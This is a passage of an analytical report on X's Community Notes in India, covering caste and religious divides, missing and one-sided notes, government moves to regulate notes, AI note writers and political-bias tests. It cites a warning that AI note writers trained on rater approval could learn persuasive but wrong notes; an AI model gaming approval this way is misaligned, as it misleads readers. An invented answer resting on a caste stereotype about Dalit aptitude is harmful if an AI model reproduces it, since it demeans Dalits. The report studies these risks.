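Indian contributors could plausibly divide along at least three lines, two of which partly overlap. One of these two separates supporters of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Hindu nationalist party, from its opponents, the largest of which is the Congress party. The other separates Hindus from Muslims, who made up about 14 percent of the population in the 2011 census. In a joint report, FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, argues that the BJP's ideology turns Muslims into outsiders by attributing foreign ancestry to them.

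Caste matches the divide between parties less closely. India's affirmative action system, known as reservation, sets aside university places and government jobs for the Scheduled Castes (largely Dalits, whom higher castes once treated as "untouchable"), the Scheduled Tribes and the Other Backward Classes. Indians call everyone else the "general category", and many of them are upper-caste Hindus. The BJP has long been strong among the upper castes, but it also needs votes from Dalits and backward classes, so a dispute over caste policy can divide its own supporters.

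The general category is a minority in India. The 2011 census counted about 17 percent of the population as Scheduled Castes and 9 percent as Scheduled Tribes, and surveys usually put the Other Backward Classes above 40 percent. The proportions among people who rate notes on X could be very different.

### Missing notes in the 2024 election

Community Notes had been open to Indian contributors for only a few weeks when Modi told a rally in Rajasthan that Manmohan Singh, his Congress predecessor as prime minister, had said Muslims had the first claim on the country's resources. *X's Community Notes Struggles To Curb Misinformation In Indian Election* (Rebelo, 2024) reports that the fact-checking site BOOM found that Modi had misquoted Singh, although Indian fact-checkers didn't all agree. Modi and the BJP also claimed that Congress had promised in its manifesto to take resources from Scheduled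 Castes and backward classes and give them to Muslims.

Deep and Krishan, who reviewed the posts for The Hindu in May 2024, found that no post by Modi or the BJP about this displayed a note. Contributors had written notes, but the notes contradicted each other. Under a BJP post with a clip of Singh's speech, some notes supported Modi and others disputed what he had said. Under a video in which Modi warned of a "vote jihad", one proposed note accused him of inciting division in breach of the election code. Another said in his defence that an opposition politician had coined the phrase.

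Hasan (2024), writing for the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, describes a similar stalemate over a campaign speech in which Anurag Thakur, a BJP minister, repeated the claim about the manifesto. One contributor proposed a note calling the claim misleading and another objected that it was a campaign opinion, but X displayed neither.

The stalemate protected Congress as well as the BJP. Hasan found dozens of proposed notes under posts in which the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi said the family of a dead soldier had not received compensation, and none of them was public. Many of the notes were openly partisan. The family had received insurance money, but the two sides disagreed about whether it counted as compensation.

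A shortage of raters probably explains some of the missing notes. Rebelo mentions a misleadingly cropped video of Gandhi. The original post showed a note, but a copy with 1.4 million views did not, because its proposed notes had too few helpful ratings. But there were enough raters to publish notes on less divisive material, such as old videos passed off as new and AI imitations of two film stars' voices that Congress social media workers had posted to attack Modi.

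This is roughly what one would expect if the axis in India follows party lines. BJP supporters defended the claim about Muslims and the party's opponents rejected it, so a party axis would have separated the people who disagreed. If so, accurate notes would have failed because bridging worked as designed, not because of axis mismatch. The uncorrected claims still harmed Muslims if voters believed them. Bridging also seems to have blocked notes that endorsed the claims, though a simple majority vote might have published those notes.

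### The dispute over university equity rules

The 2026 notes appeared during a national argument about discrimination in universities. Scroll reports that the University Grants Commission (UGC), which regulates Indian higher education, issued new equity rules on January 13. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, the Supreme Court had directed the UGC to write new regulations because caste discrimination on campuses was entrenched.

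Much of the opposition was to the rules' definition of caste-based discrimination, which, as quoted by India TV (2026), covered only discrimination against members of the Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Under that wording, a general-category student could be accused of caste discrimination but could not be a victim of it. Opponents also complained that the rules had no penalty for false accusations. Upper-caste students protested in several cities, and a hashtag against the UGC became one of the top trends on X.

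Supporters of the rules replied that the problem was getting worse. The Quint cites UGC figures that reported cases in central universities rose by 118 percent in five years, though some of the increase could reflect greater willingness to complain. It also points out that a general-category student could appeal to an ombudsperson. Anubhav Singh, a Dalit activist quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is India’s suspension of discrimination rules another blow for DEI?*, said that under the older guidelines universities sometimes dismissed caste abuse as ordinary hazing. Janata Weekly's *On the SC Stay of UGC Equity Rules* describes how the Supreme Court then stayed the new rules.

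### Notes under leaders' posts

Notes about caste policy soon appeared under posts by BJP leaders, including a video of Modi speaking at a business summit on February 14. According to Scroll, the note on that video alleged that government policies for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and backward classes violated the constitutional right to equality. The note later disappeared.

The best-documented case concerns Amit Shah, the home minister. At the launch of a pilot scheme for distributing subsidised food in Gandhinagar, he said that Modi had given the "first right" over the country's resources to the poor, Dalits, backward classes and tribal people. NewsDrum found at least four notes attacking the remark that were rated Helpful and visible to everyone. Two of them had hundreds of thousands of views. Other draft notes were still waiting for ratings, including one that compared Shah's words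 with the "first right" controversy from the years of Congress-led government.

That comparison also shows that Community Notes treated two similar arguments differently. In 2024, X displayed no note when the BJP accused Congress of putting Muslims first. In 2026, it displayed at least four notes when a BJP leader spoke of putting poor and lower-caste people first. The cases aren't fully comparable because India had more experienced contributors by 2026 and the notes made different kinds of claims. Still, it would be hard to argue that the system had become too cautious to publish anything political in India.

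In April, Modi posted a tribute to Jyotiba Phule, a nineteenth-century reformer who campaigned against caste. The Observer Post's *Narendra Modi’s Tribute to Jyotiba Phule Sparks Row on X* reports that several notes under the post accused Phule of being hostile to Hinduism and questioned whether he deserved praise. The article does not give each note's status, so some may have been proposed notes that only contributors could see. This makes the evidence a little weaker than for the notes on Shah's remark.

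*The Dark Side of X's Fact-Checking*, from the social justice news outlet The Mooknayak, reports cruder examples, including insulting notes under posts by Shah and a casteist one under a post by the activist Laxman Yadav. It also says that contributors targeted President Droupadi Murmu, who comes from a tribal community. Whatever one thinks about reservation, notes that consist of personal abuse are failures of the system because they don't add context.

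### The case for the notes on Shah's remark

The notes on Shah's remark made an argument that many Indians accept. Article 14 of the Constitution guarantees equality before the law, and Article 15 prohibits discrimination on grounds including caste. One Hindi note asked the government to explain how its welfare schemes were balanced and included all sections of society, and added that people in the general category are citizens too. An English note accused the government of violating both articles to win votes from the groups that benefit. Another Hindi note accused Shah and Modi of dividing people by caste.

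The phrase "first right" is open to this objection because it seems to rank citizens by group. People may oppose it without being hostile to Dalits, because they think the state should help people according to income or that caste categories in law keep caste alive. The objection to the UGC's definition of discrimination is also serious, and the Supreme Court suspended the rules in response to the challenge.

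The strongest notes, however, were misleading about the law. Article 15 expressly allows special provisions for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and backward classes, so a policy is not unconstitutional merely because it favours these groups. Shah's list also began with the poor, without restricting them to any caste. A fair note could have said that the Constitution permits such policies within limits, and that people disagree about those limits. Instead, readers saw one side of a constitutional argument presented as context that people with different views had found helpful.

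### Coordination

The Mooknayak blames a coordinated right-wing group that it says opposes the equity rules and wants to undermine the rights of Dalits, backward classes and tribal people. It presents screenshots of the notes and of people celebrating them as a "fifth pillar of democracy". The screenshots make it plausible that people were encouraging each other, but they don't show who rated the notes or whether the raters coordinated.

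A group at one end of the axis would usually need support from people at the other end to get a note published, so the number of ratings alone doesn't explain what happened. The article, however, also assumes that enough rapid approval will publish almost any note.

Coordination remains possible. The Oversight Board cites research suggesting that 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting in bad faith, can suppress helpful notes on X. But that research concerns hiding notes, which should be easier than publishing them in a system that withholds notes by default. Hundreds of angry people could also have found the same posts without coordinating, because the equity rules were causing street protests and trending on X.

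Coordination can be hard to define. The Mooknayak encourages readers and their networks to rate abusive notes as unhelpful. This is a reasonable response to abuse, but someone looking only at the resulting ratings might see an organised campaign.

### Agreement across the party divide

There is some evidence that part of the right had turned against Modi and Shah over caste. Without such a split, it would be odd for a right-wing group to attack them. An eSamskriti opinion article criticising the equity rules says general-category Hindus were angry with the BJP government, not with Scheduled Castes or Tribes. Janata Weekly, on the opposite side of the dispute, reports that people at protests against the rules shouted slogans against Modi.

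If the Indian axis separates raters by party, upper-caste BJP voters who objected to the rules would still be at the BJP's end because of their earlier ratings. They might approve of a note on Shah's remark because it attacks caste-based policy, while the BJP's opponents at the other end might approve because it embarrasses Shah. The algorithm would correctly count this as agreement between people who usually disagree, but the axis would not represent the caste division that the note was about.

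This would be axis mismatch, but it differs from the earlier example of three groups, in which both blocs were hostile to the minority. Here only one bloc would need to object to policies for disadvantaged castes. The other could approve the note for reasons unrelated to caste, and Dalits would see the same note either way.

In the simplified model with the pilot's settings and equal numbers of raters at each end, a note passes if the two ends' approval rates average at least about 66 percent. If 90 percent of the BJP's opponents approved of a note, it would pass with approval from about 42 percent of BJP supporters.

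But 90 percent is probably too high. Congress promised a caste survey in its 2024 campaign, and many opposition voters support reservation, so they would have good reason to reject a note that called such policies unconstitutional. If only half of the BJP's opponents approved, 82 percent of its supporters would also have to approve, which seems unlikely for a note attacking the party's two most powerful leaders. This explanation works only if the BJP opponents who rate notes are less committed to caste-based policy than opposition voters in general, or much more eager to embarrass the government.

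The explanation also assumes something about the axis that has not been tested, because the thirteen-country comparison left out India. The 2024 stalemate suggests that the axis is party, but a religious axis could have produced a similar stalemate.

### Too few Dalit raters

The notes would have passed more easily if few Dalits, tribal people or members of backward classes rated them. In the same simplified model, a note that everyone in the general category approved and everyone else rejected would pass as long as the other groups supplied no more than 34 percent of the raters at each end of the axis. These groups make up well over half of India's population, so if raters had the same caste makeup as the country, the note would fail by a wide margin.

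India differs from a country with a small persecuted minority, where recruiting more minority raters helps only a little. If disadvantaged castes went from a fifth of Indian raters to half, their objections could block such notes without any change to the algorithm.

X doesn't record raters' caste. But most notes about India seem to be in English, and upper-caste Indians have historically had better access to English-language education, so they are probably overrepresented among raters, though nobody knows by how much. Raters outside the general category did not necessarily all reject these notes. Some people in the backward classes may have little interest in the UGC dispute, and others may dislike the BJP enough to approve of any criticism of Shah.

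A combination of missing raters and agreement across the party divide seems the most plausible explanation. If few raters are Dalits or from backward classes, the BJP's opponents on Community Notes would be more likely to be upper-caste, and so to approve of notes against caste-based policy. This would resolve the main problem with the agreement explanation without requiring coordination. Coordination could still have sped up the process or helped the most abusive notes.

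### What the ratings could show

X's public data include the text of each note, its ratings and the history of its status. A researcher could estimate Indian raters' positions from ratings they gave before January 13, 2026, so that the UGC dispute couldn't affect the estimates. The researcher could then look at who approved of the notes on Shah's remark.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for | What could be misleading |
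|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The same people rate these notes together much more often than other contributors interested in Indian politics do | A trending dispute also draws the same people to the same posts |
| Agreement across the party divide | Approval comes from both ends of the earlier axis, including people who defended the BJP in 2024 | An organised group could contain people from both ends |
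| Too few Dalit raters | Few people reject the notes, and few regularly approve of notes that defend caste-based policy | Dalits who rate notes but don't object would look the same in the data |

The 2024 notes make this test stronger. If people who approved of the 2026 notes attacking Shah had also approved of the 2024 notes defending Modi's claim about Muslims, they would be the dissatisfied BJP supporters whom the agreement explanation requires. If nearly everyone who approved of the Shah notes had opposed the BJP in 2024, that explanation would fail, and the researcher would have to find out how a note with one-sided support had passed.

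Ratings alone can't show how many Dalits take part in Community Notes. A researcher could find a cluster of people who consistently defend reservation, but they might be upper-caste liberals. Finding out would require a voluntary, confidential survey of contributors.

The accounts by NewsDrum, The Mooknayak and The Observer Post do not analyse the ratings. It is unclear whether anyone else has done so.

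### Evidence given to the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board took the Indian example in its warning about majority prejudice from a consortium of South Asian non-governmental organisations. The Board does not name the consortium or describe any of the notes, and says only that there was "some evidence" of harm.

The Trusted Information Alliance, an Indian organisation, sent the Board a public comment that gives more detail, but it has not been confirmed as the consortium the Board had in mind. The Alliance argues that Community Notes suits simple factual errors but is poorly equipped for misinformation about caste, religion or gender, which it wants trained experts to handle. Citing a study by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, it adds that 46 percent of notes in South Asian languages showed political bias and 4.5 percent had a potentially harmful or divisive tone. Most of those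 notes never appeared publicly, so the figures reflect what contributors write more than what the algorithm approves.

The Alliance's examples also involve notes that failed to appear. In one, a contributor submitted a published fact-check in response to a polarising post that targeted a particular group, but the note stayed hidden. In another, contributors wrote notes on a manipulated video posted with Marathi text, but none got enough support. In a third, an opposition politician's post insinuated that a patient had faked injuries for a visit by Modi. Fact-checkers had established the order of events, but the post had no note.

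These cases resemble the 2024 election more than the notes on Shah's remark. They support the claim that bridging leaves minorities without corrections, but not the stronger claim that it publishes notes against them. The Alliance submitted its comment in December 2025, before the UGC issued its rules, so the comment couldn't have included the best Indian evidence for the stronger claim.

### The government's response

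The BJP government responded to the notes under its leaders' posts by trying to bring Community Notes under its control. Moneylife's *Govt Seeks X Community Notes Oversight with IT Rules Tweaks* (2026), which summarises a Hindustan Times report, says the government had flagged several notes to X earlier in the year, on posts by Modi, the education minister and another minister. Some notes disappeared, including the one on Modi's summit speech, while one under a post by President Murmu was still visible in April. X may have removed the missing notes because the government asked, but a note can also lose Helpful status when more people rate it.

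On March 30, 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft amendments to India's Information Technology Rules. The draft would extend rules written for news publishers to ordinary users who post about news and current affairs. According to Human Rights Watch, a committee of officials could review such posts and recommend anything from an apology to removal. Platforms would also have to follow a wide range of government advisories and guidelines, or lose their protection from liability for what users post. Before the draft, they were required to act on a court order or a formal government notification.

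Asked whether the draft could cover a note that corrects a minister, an official told the Hindustan Times that it would depend on the facts but "potentially could". The official said a court would have to determine who was accountable by looking at who had contributed to the note, and that X could also be liable if it had a role in curation. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said the amendments were only clarifications and gave the government no wider powers.

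Nishikant Dubey, a BJP member of parliament whose own posts had attracted notes, chairs the parliamentary committee on communications and information technology. In April, he demanded that X either disable Community Notes or pay 250 billion rupees a year as a publisher, and said the committee had conveyed this as its "unanimous view", according to LatestLY's *Nishikant Dubey Demands Tax on X Community Notes*. He cited Australia as a precedent, but a note on his post pointed out that the Australian law concerns news content. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, confirmed that no Australian law treats such notes as publishing.

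The claim of unanimity comes from Dubey alone. Deccan Chronicle's *Zuckerberg Should Apologise Over PM’s Facebook Video Removal* reports that when the committee questioned Meta in August about the temporary removal from Facebook of a video by Modi, opposition members argued that social media must leave room for dissent. That meeting wasn't about Community Notes, but the opposition members' argument makes it less likely that the whole committee wanted to abolish them.

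Critics saw the draft rules as censorship. Human Rights Watch called for their withdrawal, as did Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026). The Internet Freedom Foundation warned of a decisive shift towards government control of content. Newslaundry's *Note to self* (2026) mocked the government for treating corrections as a problem. Dhruv Garg, a policy expert quoted by Moneylife, thought the wording was broad enough to cover Wikipedia.

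The fear has some basis in recent practice. Human Rights Watch reported that X had told scores of users since February that it was blocking their posts in India, many of them satire or criticism by opposition politicians. The government issues its blocking orders in secret, so users often can't find out why a post disappeared or contest the decision. Also in February, the government cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to 3. The shorter deadline gives platforms a strong incentive to remove a note before assessing whether it is unlawful.

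Government control would be a poor remedy for either problem in India. Officials would have strong reason to remove notes that embarrass ministers, including accurate ones. One such note questioned exaggerated claims about a large AI investment in the state of Uttar Pradesh, and the deal was later cancelled. Officials would have much less reason to act on an abusive note under a post by a Dalit activist. And if courts could identify contributors, people who wanted to correct the prime minister's claims about Muslims would have to consider the legal risk, so even fewer such notes might appear.

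The ministry extended the deadline for public comments from April 14 to April 29. An official said the ministry might bring the rule on complying with government advisories into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (August 22, 2026). It is unclear whether the ministry has done so, or whether the provisions that could cover Community Notes have taken effect.

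*Tell users about takedown notices* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in early December the ministry advised platforms to share takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the users affected. This could help people find out why their notes or posts disappeared. But the advice doesn't cover blocking orders under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, one of the government's main powers to block content.

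## AI evaluation and training that take American disagreement as the standard

AI systems now write some of the Community Notes on X, and developers could use contributors' ratings to train those systems. AI companies also test whether their chatbots treat political opponents equally, and in two prominent tests the opponents are mainly American liberals and conservatives. These tests can overlook caste or religion because they fix the two sides in advance. Community Notes can also overlook them, because it learns the axis of disagreement from contributors' ratings.

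### How ratings become a training signal

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from human judgments of their answers. People rate a set of texts, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate other texts. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write texts like the high-scoring ones. A developer can also use the reward model's scores to pick the best of several drafts or to grade a finished model.

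This kind of training often relies on a small group of people choosing between two answers, so it doesn't reward agreement across a divide. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose an alternative called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The system would combine those predictions into an expected note intercept and use it as the AI writer's reward. Human contributors would still rate the finished notes, and their ratings would decide which ones X displays.

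The reward depends heavily on how users are divided into types, which Li and colleagues leave open. A developer could in principle distinguish Dalits from upper-caste Hindus, but one with only X's public data would have to sort people by their past ratings. The reward would then reflect whatever axis of disagreement those ratings had produced.

In the earlier example of three groups, the note hostile to the minority had an intercept of 0.62, and the accurate note defending the minority had an intercept of 0.21. A reward model that predicted every rating in that country perfectly would give the AI writer about three times as much reward for the hostile note. Better predictions wouldn't help, because the problem is how the score combines the predicted ratings.

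Training could also make the problem worse, because it changes what the AI writes, while the bridging algorithm only chooses among existing notes. An AI writer rewarded for notes like those X displayed about Amit Shah's remark could learn to produce more of them. Its other training would probably prevent openly abusive notes, but one-sided notes that are calm and well sourced would be harder to prevent.

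Li and colleagues warn that an AI writer could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, because raters' approval is an imperfect guide to accuracy. They also expect notes to drift towards a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest rewarding some originality to counter this. Blandness could be especially harmful where a dispute concerns a minority. A note about violence against Dalits might offend fewer people if it left out caste, but caste may be the context readers most need.

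Li and colleagues also propose adapting approved notes to similar posts elsewhere, which would save raters' time. They recognise that a bad match could damage trust, and ask whether users should be able to vote against the match itself. Unless X restricted this by country, a note approved by American raters could appear under an Indian post before any Indian had judged whether it fitted.

### AI note writers on X

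X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025. Developers run these accounts through a dedicated interface, and AI-written notes go through the same rating and bridging as notes by people. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the think tank R Street, Purnell (2026) counts 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. That was 7.4 percent of all notes, and the monthly share rose from 0.2 to 12.7 percent. X hasn't named the operators or their models, so it is unclear whether anyone has trained these writers on community ratings.

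X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. For political notes, it displayed 15.8 and 5.7 percent, so AI writers seem to win approval across the party divide more often than people do. Some of this advantage probably comes from which posts they chose. AI writers flagged manipulated media in 39.4 percent of their notes, compared with 13.3 percent for people, and raters may find it easier to agree about a doctored video than about a policy.

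*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of a single AI writer, points in the other direction. X displayed 13.07 percent of the AI's notes and 18.02 percent of the human notes. The AI submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, but it still had a higher success rate than 84.7 percent of individual human writers. The human success rate was about twice the rate in Purnell's data, so any claim that AI writers do better or worse than people depends heavily on which people and posts are compared.

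Purnell also reports that, among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8 percent of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5 percent of human notes. This measure may be a reasonable guide to quality, but it can't show how well AI writers bridge a divide because it leaves out notes that X blocked for one-sided support. The share of all notes that X displayed is more useful for judging bridging.

AI writers could help where raters are scarce. By Purnell's calculation, contributors gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every human one. But the interface lets AI accounts write notes only on posts they classify as misleading, so they can't argue that a post needs no correction. A single model's blind spot could also affect thousands of notes, because seven AI accounts wrote over 2,000 notes each, while only one human account passed 1,000.

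X also has its own AI writer, for a feature called Collaborative Notes. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), when an experienced note writer requests one, a language model drafts a note from the post, its replies, any images or video, and existing notes. Automatic checks reject drafts that aren't in English, and the system tries again up to ten times. Contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system may replace it with a revised version. As described, the feature can't correct a Marathi rumour in Marathi, though a shortage of note writers is one of the problems AI could most easily solve.

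### Tests of balance between left and right

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Another AI model then grades the two answers as even-handed if they have similar depth, engagement and evidence. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses the request.

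Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66. Two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on 92 percent of a sample of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. This suggests the AI graders are consistent, but both could still miss the same problems.

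Anthropic says it focused on current American politics and did not assess other countries. It also tested only one answer to one short prompt at a time, and weighted every topic equally regardless of how much the public cared about it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some from the platforms of the major American parties and others from cultural disputes such as gender roles. Each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than earlier models, and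 estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in actual use show signs of political bias.

The test began with conversations in American English. OpenAI says early results suggest that the main "axes of bias" are consistent across regions, so the method generalises globally, but it gives no figures. By "axes" it means the five faults, not lines of disagreement between people. ChatGPT may well amplify a user's slant in India as it does in the United States, but questions about the Mexican border, or questions with a liberal and a conservative version, may not reveal when it does so about caste.

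Training also uses American political categories. Anthropic has trained Claude towards certain character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Other traits, such as discussing different perspectives on sensitive subjects, are more general and could also apply to caste. But a model's answers can show no liberal or conservative leaning and still reflect an upper-caste point of view.

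Anthropic was still using the same 1,350 pairs in 2026. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model was more even-handed than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On the Claude website, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8 percent of answers, up from 59.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The report includes tests of responses to harmful requests in seven languages, including Hindi, but its section on political bias has no results by country or language.

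### Tests with more languages and countries

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) applied a grading method modelled on Anthropic's to 11 models in 16 languages, including Hindi. The grader judged 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs of answers uneven. All the models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, and in uneven pairs the more helpful answer was usually the one arguing for the stated position. The even-handed share depends on the grader, ranging from about 86 to 97 percent across three graders.

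A separate part of the study measured whether the text a model writes as neutral shifts with the language. Each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, and the researchers calculated where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Changing the language moved this neutral point by 0.284 on average, after a correction for noise. Changing the model moved it by 0.085, and swapping one neutral phrase for a synonym moved it by 0.163. English results are therefore a poor guide to what a Hindi speaker will read. However, the prompts in each language came from a single translation, and the synonym result shows that wording alone can move the neutral point, so part of the language effect may come from the translator's choice of words.

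Adding Hindi doesn't extend the coverage to disputes specific to India. The 14 topics are general ones such as democracy, crime and healthcare, and none is about caste. The religion topic has one side argue for "religious belief and practice" and the other against it, so a model could treat believers and atheists equally in Hindi while treating Hindus and Muslims very differently.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) replace left and right with each country's ruling and opposition blocs. Their data set contains 100 posts by politicians from each bloc in 23 countries, including India. They ask a model in seven ways whether it supports or opposes a post, and discard cases where its answers conflict. They report results for only five places: the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Palestine. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supported 4 percent of the posts by Russia's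 ruling bloc and 42 percent of those by the opposition.

This is a better starting point for India than American liberals and conservatives. But it still assumes that the main dispute is between parties, whereas the argument over university equity rules divided the BJP's own supporters. The researchers also translated every post into English, which avoids mixing the effects of language and country but could lose the caste or religious meaning of some terms.

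| Test | Sides | Topics and countries | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposing political perspectives | 150 topics, mainly American | No results by language |
| OpenAI | Liberal and conservative | 100 topics, many from American party platforms | American English |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | For and against a position | 14 general topics | 16, including Hindi |
| Osman and colleagues | Ruling and opposition blocs | Posts from 23 countries, results for 5 | English translations |

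A different design compares how a model treats two groups in the same situation. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts and swaps the countries. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8 percent. As a control, the study rewords the opening sentence without changing the countries. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave inconsistent answers even then, so much of its apparent bias was general inconsistency. The same design would work with two castes or religions, and it would need the same control.

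### Tests of caste and religious stereotypes

Some researchers have built tests around social divisions in India from the start. *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2023) collected stereotypical and anti-stereotypical examples about caste and religion in India and measured which ones language models preferred. GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-3.5 preferred the stereotype in 63 to 79 percent of the caste examples and 69 to 72 percent of the religious ones. A model with no preference would choose the stereotype about 50 percent of the time. Most of the models tested strongly preferred Indian stereotypes, especially compared with the gender and race stereotypes that Western research usually covers.

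That comparison suggests that progress in reducing American forms of prejudice may not extend to Indian ones. But all three models are old, so the percentages can't be applied to current chatbots.

*AMBEDKAR* (2025) tests some newer models and proposes a way to reduce bias while a model is generating text. In one test, models fill in the group missing from a sentence. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was skewed towards dominant castes such as Brahmins and Banias and underrepresented marginalised groups such as Valmikis and Chamars. The paper also describes a model response that reinforced the false idea that upper castes are innately more intelligent.

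Some of the paper's examples are less convincing than others. In one, the model had to name the group that "constituted the nobility in India" because of its physical power, and it answered Kshatriyas, the traditional warrior caste. The paper counts this answer as harmful, but a model could give it because it had learned how old texts describe the caste order. A test that accepts only one-word answers can't show whether the model is repeating that description or endorsing it.

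The newest model in its caste comparison appears to be GPT-OSS-20B, from August 2025. Research beyond these two tests includes *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), on caste and religion, and *FairI Tales* (2025), on fairness in Indian contexts.

### A balanced answer with a caste stereotype

An answer can pass one kind of test and fail the other. In an invented example, a tester asks a model to argue that Indian universities should keep reserved places for Scheduled Castes, and then that they should abolish them. The model writes four paragraphs each time, with equally good evidence and one caveat about the opposing view.

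Both answers are based on the claim that Dalit students have less natural aptitude for demanding subjects. The answer in favour of reserved university places is that these students couldn't get in without them, and the answer against is that the places lower standards.

This pair should score well on Anthropic's three criteria. Both answers are equally detailed and committed, both acknowledge the other side, and the model refuses neither request. The stereotype appears in both answers, so it doesn't make them unequal. A careful grader might still object to it, but the criteria don't require that. OpenAI's method grades each answer separately, but none of the five faults it covers is directly about false claims about a group.

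The stereotype is the claim about natural aptitude. An answer could accurately report that cut-off marks for reserved places are often lower and discuss schooling, income and discrimination as reasons. A test that penalised any mention of the difference in marks would mark down accurate answers as well as prejudiced ones.

A tester could check a model for caste bias by telling it that two students, one Brahmin and one Dalit, took an entrance exam, and asking which of them found it too difficult. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. If the model usually names the Dalit student, regardless of which student is mentioned first, it is relying on the stereotype.

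The caste test has the opposite weakness. Another model could pass it by repeating no stereotypes, even if it wrote an excellent case for reserved places and refused to write one against them. An Indian who opposes reservation would rightly call that model biased. A grader that treated reservation as the Indian version of American affirmative action could also misread which parties are on which side, since the BJP seeks votes from both supporters and opponents.

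### Models that have taken both kinds of test

None of the even-handedness tests described here also measures caste bias. The Claude Opus 5 report comes closest to covering both, because Anthropic also ran the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test of social stereotypes that works much like the question about the two students. Opus 5 correctly answered that there wasn't enough information in 100 percent of the ambiguous cases. The report lists age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status among the attributes covered, but doesn't mention caste. The Indian-BhED results are a reason not to assume that a good score on race carries over to caste.

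Combining results from separate studies adds little. GPT-OSS-20B appears in both *AMBEDKAR* and *Poli-Bias*, but *Poli-Bias* compares countries rather than left and right, and results from one model can't establish a relationship between two kinds of bias. Training a model to be even-handed between American liberals and conservatives might reduce caste stereotypes, for instance by making the model more careful about groups in general. It might also have no effect, or teach the model to present a stereotype as one of two respectable views. The studies don't measure which of these outcomes occurs.

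## Ways to make bridging follow local divides

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to adapt Community Notes to countries with other divides. In the earlier example of two large blocs and a 10 percent minority, a complete fix would hide the note hostile to the minority and publish the accurate note defending the minority. Most proposals would only hide the hostile note, and some would do neither.

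### Separate models

X's group models exclude disputes from elsewhere, but they don't cover some of the communities that need them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that none of the 149 published notes in Greek script got its status from a group model. X had assigned no group to 1,885 of the 1,921 Greek-script notes in their data.

Separate models could also make it easier for notes in small languages to pass. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that the penalty on note intercepts works like adding about nine ratings to every note, each showing no approval beyond what the axis and the rater's leniency predict. To reach the 0.40 threshold, a note with 100 real ratings then needs an average unexplained approval of 0.44, and a note with 19, the median for Greek, needs 0.59. The number of added ratings is proportional to the average number of ratings per note. If X scaled the penalty the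 same way for a language whose notes average a third as many ratings, the penalty would be equal to only three added ratings, and the note with 19 ratings would need 0.46.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate suggests temporarily lowering the threshold for underrepresented languages, but Andreou and Sirivianos consider this the riskiest option because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small, cohesive community.

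A model fitted to one country or language still has only one axis, which is unlikely to capture the division between a small minority and everyone else. A model fitted to notes on one topic is more likely to capture it. In the earlier table of variances, the minority division explained 0.0029 and the party division 0.036, largely because only 5 percent of notes concerned the minority. In a model fitted to those notes alone, the minority division would explain 0.058. If the parties still differed on 40 percent of the notes, their division would stay at 0.036, and the axis would follow the minority division instead. With the same rating gaps, this would require the minority to make up more than about 6 percent of the raters.

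This would be an improvement. However, under X's 2024 design a topic model can only block notes, so it could stop the hostile note without helping the accurate one appear.

The Center similarly proposes that X could cluster contributors by how they rate "known divisive topics" and then require approval from more than one cluster. It gives pro-government and opposition-leaning contributors as an example of two clusters. In India, those clusters would again divide contributors by party, so the choice of topics would matter a great deal.

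### A second axis and its zero point

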